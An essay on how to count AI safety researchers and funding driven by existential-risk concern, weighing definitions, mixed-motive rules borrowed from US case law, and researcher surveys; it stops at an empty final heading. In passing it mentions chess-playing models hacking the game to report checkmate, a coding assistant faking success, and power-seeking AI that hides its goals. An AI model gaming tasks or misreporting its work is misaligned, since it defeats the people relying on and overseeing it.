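# How to Count AI Safety Researchers and Funding Motivated by Existential Risk

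## Why people count researchers motivated by existential risk

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Some of the people who do or fund it want to stop advanced AI from wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Others work on much the same problems because faulty systems hurt users or cost companies money, or because the problems are interesting, and many people have several of these reasons. People have tried to estimate how much of the field is motivated by preventing such a catastrophe. Their estimates depend heavily on how they decide whom to count, and the right way to decide depends on what the estimate is for.

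The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. Such a risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the drastic and permanent loss of what that life could become. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if humanity could recover from it. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives one version of the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long plans, but developers cannot reliably choose what goals those systems end up with. Having more resources and staying switched on would help a system achieve almost any long-term goal, so a capable enough system might take control away from people. 80,000 Hours is unsure how likely this is, but thinks even a 1% chance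 of extinction would deserve serious attention.

Wanting to reduce that risk, where this is a reason for which someone does or funds the research, is the existential-risk motive.

Alignment research is the part of AI safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue what people intend. The failures it deals with can be mundane. For example, when researchers told some AI models to win at chess, the models hacked the game program so that it reported checkmate. Other AI safety research has different goals, such as measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

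Many of the people who first took existential risk from AI seriously came from two heavily overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. EA is a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and then do it. Its causes include existential risk, global poverty and animal welfare. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members developed many early arguments about AI risk.

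*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety from its origins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned philosophical worries into five technical problems. One of the five is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, much as the chess models did. This step makes it much harder to count researchers motivated by existential risk, because people who don't take extinction seriously can also work on reward hacking, and their papers may not reveal why they wrote them.

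People who count AI safety researchers often use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people, so a professor who spends half her time on alignment adds half an FTE.

### The dispute of 2022

In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that who does alignment research depends on how suddenly AI advances.

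If AI advances suddenly, in a "fast takeoff", the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, and hardly anyone new has a reason to work on it. In that case, he wrote, one should assume that people motivated by existential risk cause most of the alignment research that happens. If AI advances gradually, systems far too weak to threaten anyone's survival already misbehave in ways that annoy customers, and companies pay engineers to fix them. Industry then does a great deal of alignment research, and researchers motivated by existential risk become the minority.

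Shlegeris cared about the difference because it changes what such a researcher should do. If the advance is sudden, she can pick an important technical problem and try to solve it. If it is gradual, she should first work out which problems industry won't work on. One of his examples of what industry would do anyway was debate, a proposed method in which two copies of an AI system argue and a person judges which one wins. He had once thought only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with it, but by 2022 he expected ordinary developers to use simple versions of it by default.

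David Krueger objected to the claim about the sudden case, replying that by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people without the existential-risk motive already did most of the research. He also thought that Shlegeris's conclusion did not follow from the premise. Krueger takes the danger seriously, and with Andrew Critch he wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for AI researchers who already care about preventing an existential catastrophe.

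Krueger seems to be right about the logic. If AI risk never comes to look more obvious, that is a reason to expect the mix of researchers to stay roughly the same, so people motivated by existential risk would be the majority only if they already are. Shlegeris's claim is a little easier to defend than this suggests, because he wrote "cause" and not "do". A donor who fears extinction also causes alignment research when they pay an engineer who is indifferent to the risk. Another participant in the discussion remarked that the word was vague.

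Much therefore depends on what the field looked like in 2022, and Krueger and Shlegeris may have been counting different things. Krueger guessed that Shlegeris might count only work likely to scale to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, or only work motivated by existential safety. He wrote that defining the field by that motive was "basically circular".

### How the circle works

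Imagine someone who wants to test the claim that most alignment research comes from people with the existential-risk motive.

1. She needs two numbers: the total amount of alignment research, and the part of it that comes from people with the motive.
2. To get the total, she has to decide what counts as alignment research. She decides to admit only work that people do because of existential risk.
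3. An engineer who gets a chatbot to follow instructions better, in order to please customers, now falls outside the total, however useful her results are.
4. Everyone left in the total has the motive, since having it was the condition of entry.
5. The share comes out at 100%. It would have come out at 100% whatever the engineers and everyone else were doing.

Defining the field by motive can hide growth in industrial research. Suppose 1,000 people work on making AI systems do what people intend, and 300 of them do it because of existential risk. Those 300 make up 30% of the field if the field is defined by subject and 100% if it is defined by motive. If industry then hires another 1,000 people for commercial reasons, the first share falls to 15% and the second stays at 100%. Growth in industrial research distinguishes Shlegeris's gradual scenario from his sudden one, and counting by motive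 would miss it.

Shlegeris never said that he defines the field this way. But in *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collected statements from safety researchers and organizations and found that many of them treat catastrophic risks from future systems as the field's only or main concern. One example is a 2020 introduction by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo opens with the concern that motivates the research, which is that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves whose goals conflict with their own. Defining the field by catastrophic subject matter is not strictly circular, because a person could study extinction scenarios out of curiosity or for the salary, but it comes close if most people who choose that subject do so because they fear the outcome. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather count all research aimed at reducing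 harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation.

Definitions of alignment mostly support Krueger's position. 80,000 Hours lists six from the research literature. All of them describe the AI system, such as whether it is trying to do what its operator wants or whether it acts in the interests of humans, and none includes the researcher's reasons. By most of these definitions, the engineer with the chatbot is doing alignment research.

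*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers from the wider safety field, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, on undesirable behavior, included the topic closest to the old worries, how to build agents that accept correction. This fits Krueger's view only loosely. The review used a very broad search term, any word beginning with "robust", and left out forums such as LessWrong, where many researchers with the existential-risk motive write. It also classified papers by risk, not by their writers' motives.

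The other definition Krueger considered was work likely to scale to superintelligent systems. This definition isn't circular, because whether a technique will scale is a fact about the technique. But nobody could check that fact in 2022, so a counter would have had to rely on someone's judgement. Krueger thought the existential-risk community had been far too dismissive of approaches that looked hacky. If he was right, a count based on that community's judgement would unfairly leave out other people's work and give nearly the same result as the circular definition. One reader asked him for examples of good alignment research by people not motivated by existential risk. The request was fair, but deciding which research is "good" requires the same kind of judgement.

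### What people want the number for

Effective altruists often ask how neglected a problem is because they think one more person makes more difference where few people are working. To help answer that question for AI risk, Hilton (2023) estimated a total of about 400 FTEs in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* 80,000 Hours has since compared its own rough guess of a few thousand people with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental group with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

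Researchers' motives matter little for judging how neglected existential risk from AI is. If an engineer who only wants a better product solves part of the problem, nobody else has to solve that part. Counting only people motivated by existential risk would therefore make the problem look more neglected than it is. An estimate of neglect should include all work that lowers the risk. It should also leave out research that is labeled as safety but does nothing about existential risk, because including it would make the problem look less neglected than it is.

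Shlegeris wanted to forecast who would do the work later, and motive matters a great deal for that because someone's reason for doing research is a clue to when they will stop. Companies respond to incentives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. None was mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems.

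Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research could benefit companies by improving their reputation, helping them comply with regulation or making their products more useful. They identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect companies' incentives to become much stronger: risks from interacting systems, small deliberate demonstrations of misaligned models, and systems that are safe by design. Shlegeris wanted researchers motivated by existential risk to look for gaps like these.

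Company papers are imperfect evidence of what industry does for ordinary reasons, however, because reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of all three companies. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis, partly because the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. A forecaster testing Shlegeris's argument has to consider those values, because she needs to know how much of the research on each topic would continue without anyone who fears extinction. Customers won't buy a house-cleaning robot that attacks its owner, but as 80,000 Hours argues, that pressure does little to stop a system that hides its goals, so industry could do most of the alignment research and still neglect the part that matters most for survival.

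Other people want to describe who shapes the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) portrays an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, whose founding ideas come from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. The paper examines how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

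Headcounts are a poor measure of this group's influence. A grantmaker who chooses among fifty projects probably shapes the field more than any one of the fifty teams, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' observation that a relatively small group has outsized influence over policy. A useful count would weight people by their influence. It might also give less weight to private motives than to shared ideas, since a student who joined for the career prospects can pass on the community's assumptions as well as anyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that where the field's boundary is drawn also influences whom the public and politicians treat as experts.

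Ahmed and colleagues chose to study this one community and did not explore parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in any depth. That is reasonable for a portrait, but their study can't show what share of safety research the community produces. *A genealogy of AI safety* has a broader scope, with a table of 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. In it, money and research attention rarely coincide, and one tends to trail the other by years. Two people who described the field in the same year, one from its grants and the other from its papers, could easily disagree about who was leading it.

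### Five indicators

A forecaster needs to know researchers' motives, but nobody can observe a motive. People who count researchers therefore rely on an indicator, an observable fact used in place of the motive. Some ask researchers why they do the work. Others check whether a researcher belongs to the effective altruist or rationalist communities. Some count the research that funders concerned about existential risk pay for. Many use an organization's stated mission and count the staff who work on it. Others read the research and count the work on topics they associate with existential risk.

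## What it means for research to be motivated by existential risk

A researcher has the existential-risk motive only if her wish to see existential risk reduced is one of her reasons for doing her research. Suppose an engineer worries about human extinction and gives money to groups that try to prevent it, but tests chatbots for a living because no other employer would sponsor his visa. His work does not count, because his worry about extinction is not one of his reasons for doing it.

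A researcher who wants to reduce existential risk mostly so that her own children survive is as much motivated by it as one who cares about people in the distant future. But the disaster she wants to prevent must be existential, so wanting to stop AI from helping a terrorist kill a million people is not enough by itself.

People are rarely this precise about their own work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, introduced an essay on interpretability by promising to explain "why AI will go better if we have it". On its own, that phrase could mean that humanity survives or that fewer products fail.

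### Belief, effect and topic

A researcher can believe the risk is high without being motivated by it. An engineer might put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, conclude that nothing she does will change the odds, and build safety filters because the job pays well. Conversely, someone who accepts 80,000 Hours' argument that even a 1% chance deserves serious attention could devote his career to a danger he considers unlikely. A survey that asks researchers for their probability of extinction would count the engineer and might miss the second person.

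Work can also reduce existential risk when nobody involved is thinking about that risk. Suppose customers complain that a coding assistant fakes success, so a programmer trains it to admit when it has failed a task. If the same technique later stops a much more capable system from hiding what it has done, she will have made extinction less likely without intending to.

People with the motive can also do work that fails to help or makes things worse. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) lists cases where research done in the name of alignment has made AI more capable or plausibly will. Training language models on human feedback makes them more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, kept some of its theoretical work secret because its staff thought the work might speed up AI development.

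Finally, a researcher's motive is separate from their topic. A doctoral student might study the inner workings of neural networks because her adviser has a grant for it and she enjoys the puzzles. Someone motivated by existential risk can also work on a topic that looks like the opposite of safety. Ngo guessed that some people who build Anthropic's largest models do it so that alignment researchers have powerful models to study.

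### One paper, several motives

The people and organizations behind a single paper can have different motives. Suppose two researchers at a company publish a paper on how language models store facts. One is curious, and the other proposed the project because he hopes it will help detect deception in dangerous systems. Their employer wants a product that regulators will trust, and a foundation worried about extinction paid for the computing time.

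Whether this paper is motivated by existential risk depends on whose motive is counted. One of the two researchers was motivated by it, as was the foundation, but the employer was not. The project also qualifies if its motive is taken to be the reason someone started it. A count of people would naturally use the researchers' motives, while a count of dollars would use the funder's purpose. Either count can be sensible, but adding them together would count the same work twice.

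An employer's motive is the hardest to determine because an employer is many people. In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, a study of how American law treats people who act for several reasons, Verstein (2018) remarks that the analysis gets more complicated when a court looks for the motive of a group. Courts have had to consider the motives of a hospital, of Congress and of the voters of California. Amodei's essay is evidence about what Anthropic's leaders want, but it is much weaker evidence about what an engineer who joined last month wants. It would be a mistake to count every employee as motivated by existential risk because of that essay.

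### Three rules for counting mixed motives

After choosing whose motive to count, one still has to decide how to count people with several motives. This includes nearly everyone, if only because researchers need a salary. There are three obvious rules for counting them.

- The contributing-motive rule counts the work if existential risk is one of the reasons for it.
- The primary-motive rule counts the work if existential risk is the strongest reason for it.
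- The but-for rule counts the work only if it would not have been done without the existential-risk motive.

The rules can classify the same people very differently. In a hypothetical team of ten, two do the work only because they are concerned about existential risk. For three others, that concern is the main reason, though one of them would do the work anyway. For another three, it is a minor reason, and all of them would do the work anyway. The last two don't care about existential risk.

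A fourth option is to give each person a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much of their motivation comes from existential risk. The table uses weights of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

| Role of existential risk | People | Contributing-motive rule | Primary-motive rule | But-for rule | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reason | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Main reason, would not do the work without it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
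| Main reason, would do the work anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Minor reason, would do the work anyway | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Not a reason | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4.4 |

A journalist could truthfully report that existential risk motivates either 80% or 40% of this team. In a field of 1,000 people with the same mix, the two counts would differ by 400, even if both were based on correct information about everyone's reasons.

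In this team, everyone who passes the but-for rule also passes the primary-motive rule, but a person can pass the first and fail the second. For example, a programmer might have two job offers that are about equally well paid and equally interesting, and choose the one in AI safety because she is slightly worried about extinction. Pay and interest explain most of why she works there, so she fails the primary-motive rule. She passes the but-for rule because she would have taken the other job without the worry.

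Weighting people by motivation avoids treating someone who is 51% motivated by existential risk as completely different from someone who is 49% motivated by it, but the weights are hard to choose. The team's total falls to 3.8 with weights of 0.5 for a main reason and 0.1 for a minor one, and rises to 5.3 with 0.7 and 0.4. I can't see what observation would show that 0.6 is right and 0.7 is wrong.

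The total also doesn't show how the concern is spread across people. Ten people with a weight of 0.44 each would give the same total of 4.4. They might all leave if another field doubled its salaries, while the two devoted members of the invented team probably would not.

### How courts handle mixed motives

Judges have dealt with this problem for decades, because whether an act is legal often depends on why someone did it. An American employer may fire a worker for missing work but not for being black. If the employer had both reasons, the court needs a rule for deciding whether the firing was legal.

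The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) concerned an Ohio teacher without tenure. Doyle had called a radio station and told it about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then declined to rehire him. The superintendent cited both the call, which the Constitution protected, and an obscene gesture Doyle had made at students, which it did not protect.

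The trial court ordered the board to reinstate Doyle because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. That standard resembles the contributing-motive rule, but with a higher bar. The Supreme Court unanimously found that standard insufficient. Once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the trial court should have applied a but-for test by asking whether the board could prove that it would have let him go anyway.

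The disagreement was sharper in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, and she had helped win a $25 million government contract. The firm put her candidacy on hold. The trial judge found that the partners had a genuine complaint about her harsh treatment of staff, but that stereotypes about women had also influenced them. The partner who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely" and wear make-up.

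The firm argued that it had broken the law only if Hopkins's sex was decisive, and that she had to prove it was. Hopkins argued that it was enough for her sex to have played any part. Four justices took a position in between, under which Hopkins had to show that her sex played a motivating part, and the firm could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision even if her sex had played no part.

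Justice Sandra Day O'Connor read the law as requiring but-for causation, but she agreed that the firm should bear the burden of proof in this case. Her separate U.S. Supreme Court opinion includes the remark that the but-for test sometimes "demands the impossible". Nobody can observe what the partners would have decided about a man with the same record.

The same difficulty arises in counting researchers. A court can make the employer bear the burden of proof, since the employer created the doubt by mixing a forbidden reason with a legitimate one. Researchers do nothing wrong by having several reasons, so a counter can't fairly put the burden on anyone and should give a range instead. If nobody knew what the six people with mixed motives on the invented team would have done without their concern about existential risk, the but-for count would be anywhere from 2 to 8.

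In 1991, Congress changed the rule for cases like Hopkins's. An employer now breaks the law if sex or race was a motivating factor, and proving that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the worker can win. Other kinds of discrimination kept a test that is stricter for workers. As Verstein points out, an employer with mixed motives would lose a case about race but could win one about age or disability.

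Verstein calculates that more than a thousand standards for mixed motives are possible, of which courts commonly use four. Three correspond to the contributing-motive, primary-motive and but-for rules. The fourth requires the motive to be the only one. It would count two people on the invented team, and probably almost nobody in a real field where everyone draws a salary.

He also complains that judges seldom choose a standard by asking what the law is trying to achieve, and that they often reject one alternative and adopt another as if there were only two. People who count researchers can avoid this, because they usually know what they want the number for. The legal cases are a less useful guide to researchers' motives over time, because a court asks why someone made one decision at one moment, whereas a researcher repeatedly decides whether to stay, and her reasons may change.

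### When either reason would have been enough

The but-for rule fails when a person has two reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose a researcher studies neural networks because they fascinate her and because she fears extinction, and she would do the work for either reason alone. The rule then implies that neither is a reason for her work, even though she does it for both.

The four justices in *Price Waterhouse* made this objection with an example from physics. Two forces push an object, and either alone would have moved it. Under but-for causation, neither force caused the movement, which the justices thought could not be right. During oral argument, a justice had raised the same problem with the firm's lawyer, asking what happens when an employer has two independently sufficient causes and one is illegal.

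The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* in that case fixes this problem by counting a motive if it was sufficient by itself or necessary in combination with other motives. The fascinated and frightened researcher now counts, because her fear would have been sufficient. Someone who needs both a salary and a fear of extinction to take the job also counts, because her fear was necessary. On the invented team, the count would rise from 4 to 5 if concern about existential risk would have been enough by itself for the one person whose main reason it is but who would do the work without it.

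The repair makes the rule describe people's motives more accurately, but it requires answering a second hypothetical question. The repair is unnecessary for some purposes, such as testing Shlegeris's argument. A forecaster doing that wants to know how much research would stop without concern about existential risk. The fascinated researcher would carry on, so the forecaster is right to leave her out, even though existential risk is one of her reasons.

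A forecaster also has to ask whether someone else would have done the same research. If one of the team's two most devoted members had never cared about extinction, she might have become a doctor, and the company might have hired somebody else to run the same experiments. In that case, the but-for count of people would include her, but the but-for count of research would exclude her experiments because the company would have run them anyway.

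### Ngo and the case of Chris Olah

All of these rules work only if someone can find out a researcher's motives. In August 2024, Ngo and several readers of his post argued about whether motives are easier or harder to judge than the research itself.

Ngo tried to define alignment research without referring to motives. He rejected sorting research by its effects, because effects are hard to predict and alignment researchers disagree about which ones are good. He proposed sorting it by content instead, with research counting as closer to alignment the more it deals with worst-case behavior and with what goes on inside a model. He also thought that published comparisons of how many researchers work on alignment and on capabilities were very misleading, since most machine learning research improves narrow applications and belongs in neither group.

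One commenter preferred to define alignment research more simply, as research aimed primarily at making AI systems aligned. This definition also relies on primary motive, but the motive need not be concern about existential risk. It would include work by a programmer who wants aligned systems because they sell better.

Ngo replied that many researchers who study the inside of neural networks simply want to understand them. The commenter classified that as basic science, neither alignment nor capabilities research. Ngo worried more that judging research by its motives favors an in-group. He wrote that science has often advanced through people the establishment disliked.

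The commenter answered that motives are easier to judge, and less subjective, because people usually just state them. This is a good argument, because deciding whether a paper will help prevent a catastrophe requires a view about how AI will develop, and Ngo had noted how widely experts disagree. Yudkowsky regards most existing alignment research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended training on human feedback, which he helped develop. A researcher can report her motives without settling these disagreements. The commenter also wanted the definition for persuading people to work on alignment, not for ranking them, and a person's own knowledge of her goals may be enough for that purpose.

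Ngo used the example of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the best-known interpretability researchers, to show what was wrong with the definition. He thought Olah had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment, and argued that it would be very odd if someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. To classify an unfamiliar writer, a reader would have to find out how close that person was to the AI safety community.

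There is evidence for both of Olah's motives. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compares neural networks to an alien organism that has landed on Earth and says everybody would be rushing to understand it, which sounds like curiosity. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written when he led a team at OpenAI, treats his views on the dangers of advanced AI as distinctive and valuable. Holding those views doesn't prove that they motivate his work, but Ngo had talked to him and was confident that Olah cared about alignment.

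Ngo could not tell whether Olah's motivation was 10% curiosity and 90% concern about alignment, or the other way round, and suspected that the proportion was "probably not even a meaningful thing to measure". If that is right, fractional weights have a serious problem, because Olah could add either 0.9 or 0.1 to the total and talking to him further would not settle which.

Ngo saw Olah's curiosity as a strength. He thought that great breakthroughs had mostly come from people with an intrinsic interest in their subject, such as Darwin and Newton. He would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cared deeply about AI going well but found neural networks dull. He also worried that if funders gave alignment grants according to motive, the money would go to people who had learned to say the right things. The commenter agreed that funders should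 judge whether a proposal is useful and denied having suggested otherwise.

Others in the discussion thought that motives make more difference to the work. One participant would rather hire the person who cares, and gave the example of Sam Marks, who tries to make interpretability techniques useful. The same participant conceded that Marks builds on the work of people who did not start from that goal. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered Olah's research interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment, and thought that Olah's motivation basically explained why. When another reader asked whether he had inferred the irrelevance from the motivation, Habryka said he had instead judged the research by his own detailed models of the alignment problem.

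Habryka's answer helps Ngo's side, because even Habryka, who believes that motives shape research, had to look at the research to find out whether it was any good. Ngo therefore has the better argument about how to define alignment research. But his definition can't be used to measure how much research is motivated by existential risk, because Olah's papers would be in the same place on Ngo's scale whether Olah wrote them out of curiosity or fear.

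The commenter's claim that people usually state their motives is also more accurate for some rules than for others. After talking to Olah and reading his writing, Ngo was sure that Olah cares about alignment. If that concern extends to humanity's survival and is one of the reasons for his work, Olah counts under the contributing-motive rule, and nobody has to estimate what percentage of his motivation it makes up. The primary-motive rule requires comparing Olah's motives, which Ngo could not do. The but-for rule requires knowing what Olah would have done if he had never worried about AI, and he might well have studied neural networks anyway, perhaps at a different company and with different questions.

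## Asking researchers about their motives

The simplest way to learn why someone does AI safety research is to ask them, but people who survey AI researchers rarely do. They usually want to learn about AI, so they treat researchers as experts and ask when machines will outperform people, how likely a catastrophe is, or which risks are worst. Anyone counting researchers by motive has to rely on the answers to those questions.

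Interviewers inside the safety field have asked about similar topics. The questions in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) include when AI will be able to do nearly all paid mental work, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, which research would reduce that risk most, and what mistakes the AI safety community has made. A researcher could answer all of these without revealing why she took her job.

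Surveys can ask researchers about their motives directly. *Optimists at Heart* (2022), a study of research on AI in games, asked 114 people with papers at two conferences what motivated them. Only 27 replied, and the paper treats its numbers as anecdotal. In AI safety, a commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentioned a survey of 70 people that was basically about "what converted you" to taking AI risk seriously. That is closer to asking about motives for working on AI safety, but it is still a question about beliefs.

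### What worries AI researchers most

In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that only 3% of AI researchers prioritize existential risks.

The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020. It received 4,260 usable responses, of which 3,718 answered the open question. One researcher read a tenth of these answers and sorted them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer by hand. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people's.

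The 3% figure depends on how the team divided concerns into codes, since it coded "alignment and control" (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

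Adding the percentages for the three codes could count some people twice, because an answer about losing control of AI and going extinct might have two of them. The published percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%, so many answers must have had more than one. The three codes together cover 4.0% of answers if every answer about existential risk or disempowerment also had the alignment code, and 8.4% if no answer had more than one of the three.

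Two smaller codes are also relevant. "Advanced AI" (2.0%) covered worries about superintelligent or sentient systems, and "safety" (1.6%) included an answer from someone who thought that AI with general human-like abilities was approaching and that nobody was ready for it.

| Codes included | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 3.4% | 126 |
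| Existential risk, alignment and control | 4.0% | 7.4% | 149–275 |
| The same, plus disempowerment | 4.0% | 8.4% | 149–312 |
| The same, plus advanced AI and safety | 4.0% | 12.0% | 149–446 |

The true shares may be nearer the high end. Four codes for harmful or careless use of AI add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them, so few answers had more than one. But worries about extinction and about control may occur together more often. Anyone with the coded answers could quickly settle the question.

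Stricter coding could also lower the count. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their existential-risk code as fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which is broader than Bostrom's definition. Their disempowerment code covers people who fear that automation will make life less meaningful. Someone who worries about unaligned AI making high-stakes decisions might be thinking of decisions in hospitals rather than existential risk.

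Using this survey to count motives has two main problems that recoding can't fix. First, the team asked for only one worry, so a researcher who put misinformation first and extinction a close second probably left extinction out. Second, a worry need not be a reason for someone's work, as with the engineer who needed a visa. The sample even included scientists who apply AI in other fields. The share of AI researchers motivated by existential risk could therefore be higher or lower than 3.4%.

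### Why other surveys give much higher numbers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks for probabilities instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of its October 2023 survey and appeared in a journal two years later. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

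These surveys differ in wording, whom they reached and how many people replied. Wording probably explains most of the gap, since the same person could give all the answers. For example, a university researcher might worry most about deepfakes, put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10%, and agree that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophes. She would be counted in Field's 78% and in the AI Impacts survey's 38–51%, but not in the 3.4%.

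Respondents can also agree with several statements, whereas naming a single top worry means leaving out the rest. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statement that 78% agreed with is also about what researchers in general should do, and it covers catastrophes that humanity would survive.

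Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship, but they made up only about 9% of respondents, so their answers explain little of the high figure. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, leaving them out would lower the result only from 78% to about 76%.

The choice of respondents can matter much more when the question is about probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly reworded AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the earlier survey of AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, but some of the gap may also come from the new wording, the use of answer ranges and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

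Response rates were low in all three surveys, at about 4% for UCL's, 10% for Field's and 15% for AI Impacts'. Low rates distort the result only if people's views affect whether they reply. If the researchers who worry most about existential risk were twice as likely as others to answer the UCL question, the true share would be about 1.7% instead of 3.4%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6%. A bias of that size matters for a headcount, but it can't explain the difference between 3.4% and 78%.

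Critics have accused AI Impacts of attracting alarmed respondents and putting off skeptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part.

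Grace has a good reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear, and their median estimate for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%.

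This last result supports the survey, but it also shows why nobody should use the survey to count motives. The lowest option for how much thought people had given the subject came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." A researcher who can't remember thinking about a danger may well put its probability at 5%, but that danger isn't why she does her work.

The question about prior thought is more informative. Only 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, "a particular interest of mine". Most people who do research because of existential risk from AI would presumably choose it, and AI Impacts uses the figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. The figure would also include an economist who studies how AI would affect wages.

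### Asking people who work on AI safety

Surveys of AI safety researchers have mostly been about probabilities too. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a survey sent in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. It asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers from the 44 people who replied were 20% and 30%, respectively.

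Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10% chance of drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. On the closest question in his survey, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations gave an answer above 10%. One respondent put both risks in the survey at around 2%. Counting only people above 10% as motivated by existential risk would have excluded eight of the 19, although all of them were working on long-term AI risk. Some of the eight may have had other reasons for doing this work, but we can't tell which ones from the probabilities they gave.

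A newer survey covered more influential people. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers gave a median estimate of 25%, with a range from 5% to 95%.

One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most influential members of that group, polled them, and then presented these results as what leaders in AI safety agreed on. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organizer accepted that the event selected for certain views, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, but thought many attendees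 had answered before reading the memos.

This is a strong objection to using the survey to find out what safety researchers think. Selection is an even bigger problem for counting motives, because the organizers sought people who work on existential risk. If they had asked attendees whether they wanted to reduce that risk, nearly everyone would have said yes, and anyone counting motives would have learned almost nothing about researchers who weren't there.

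### What a signature shows

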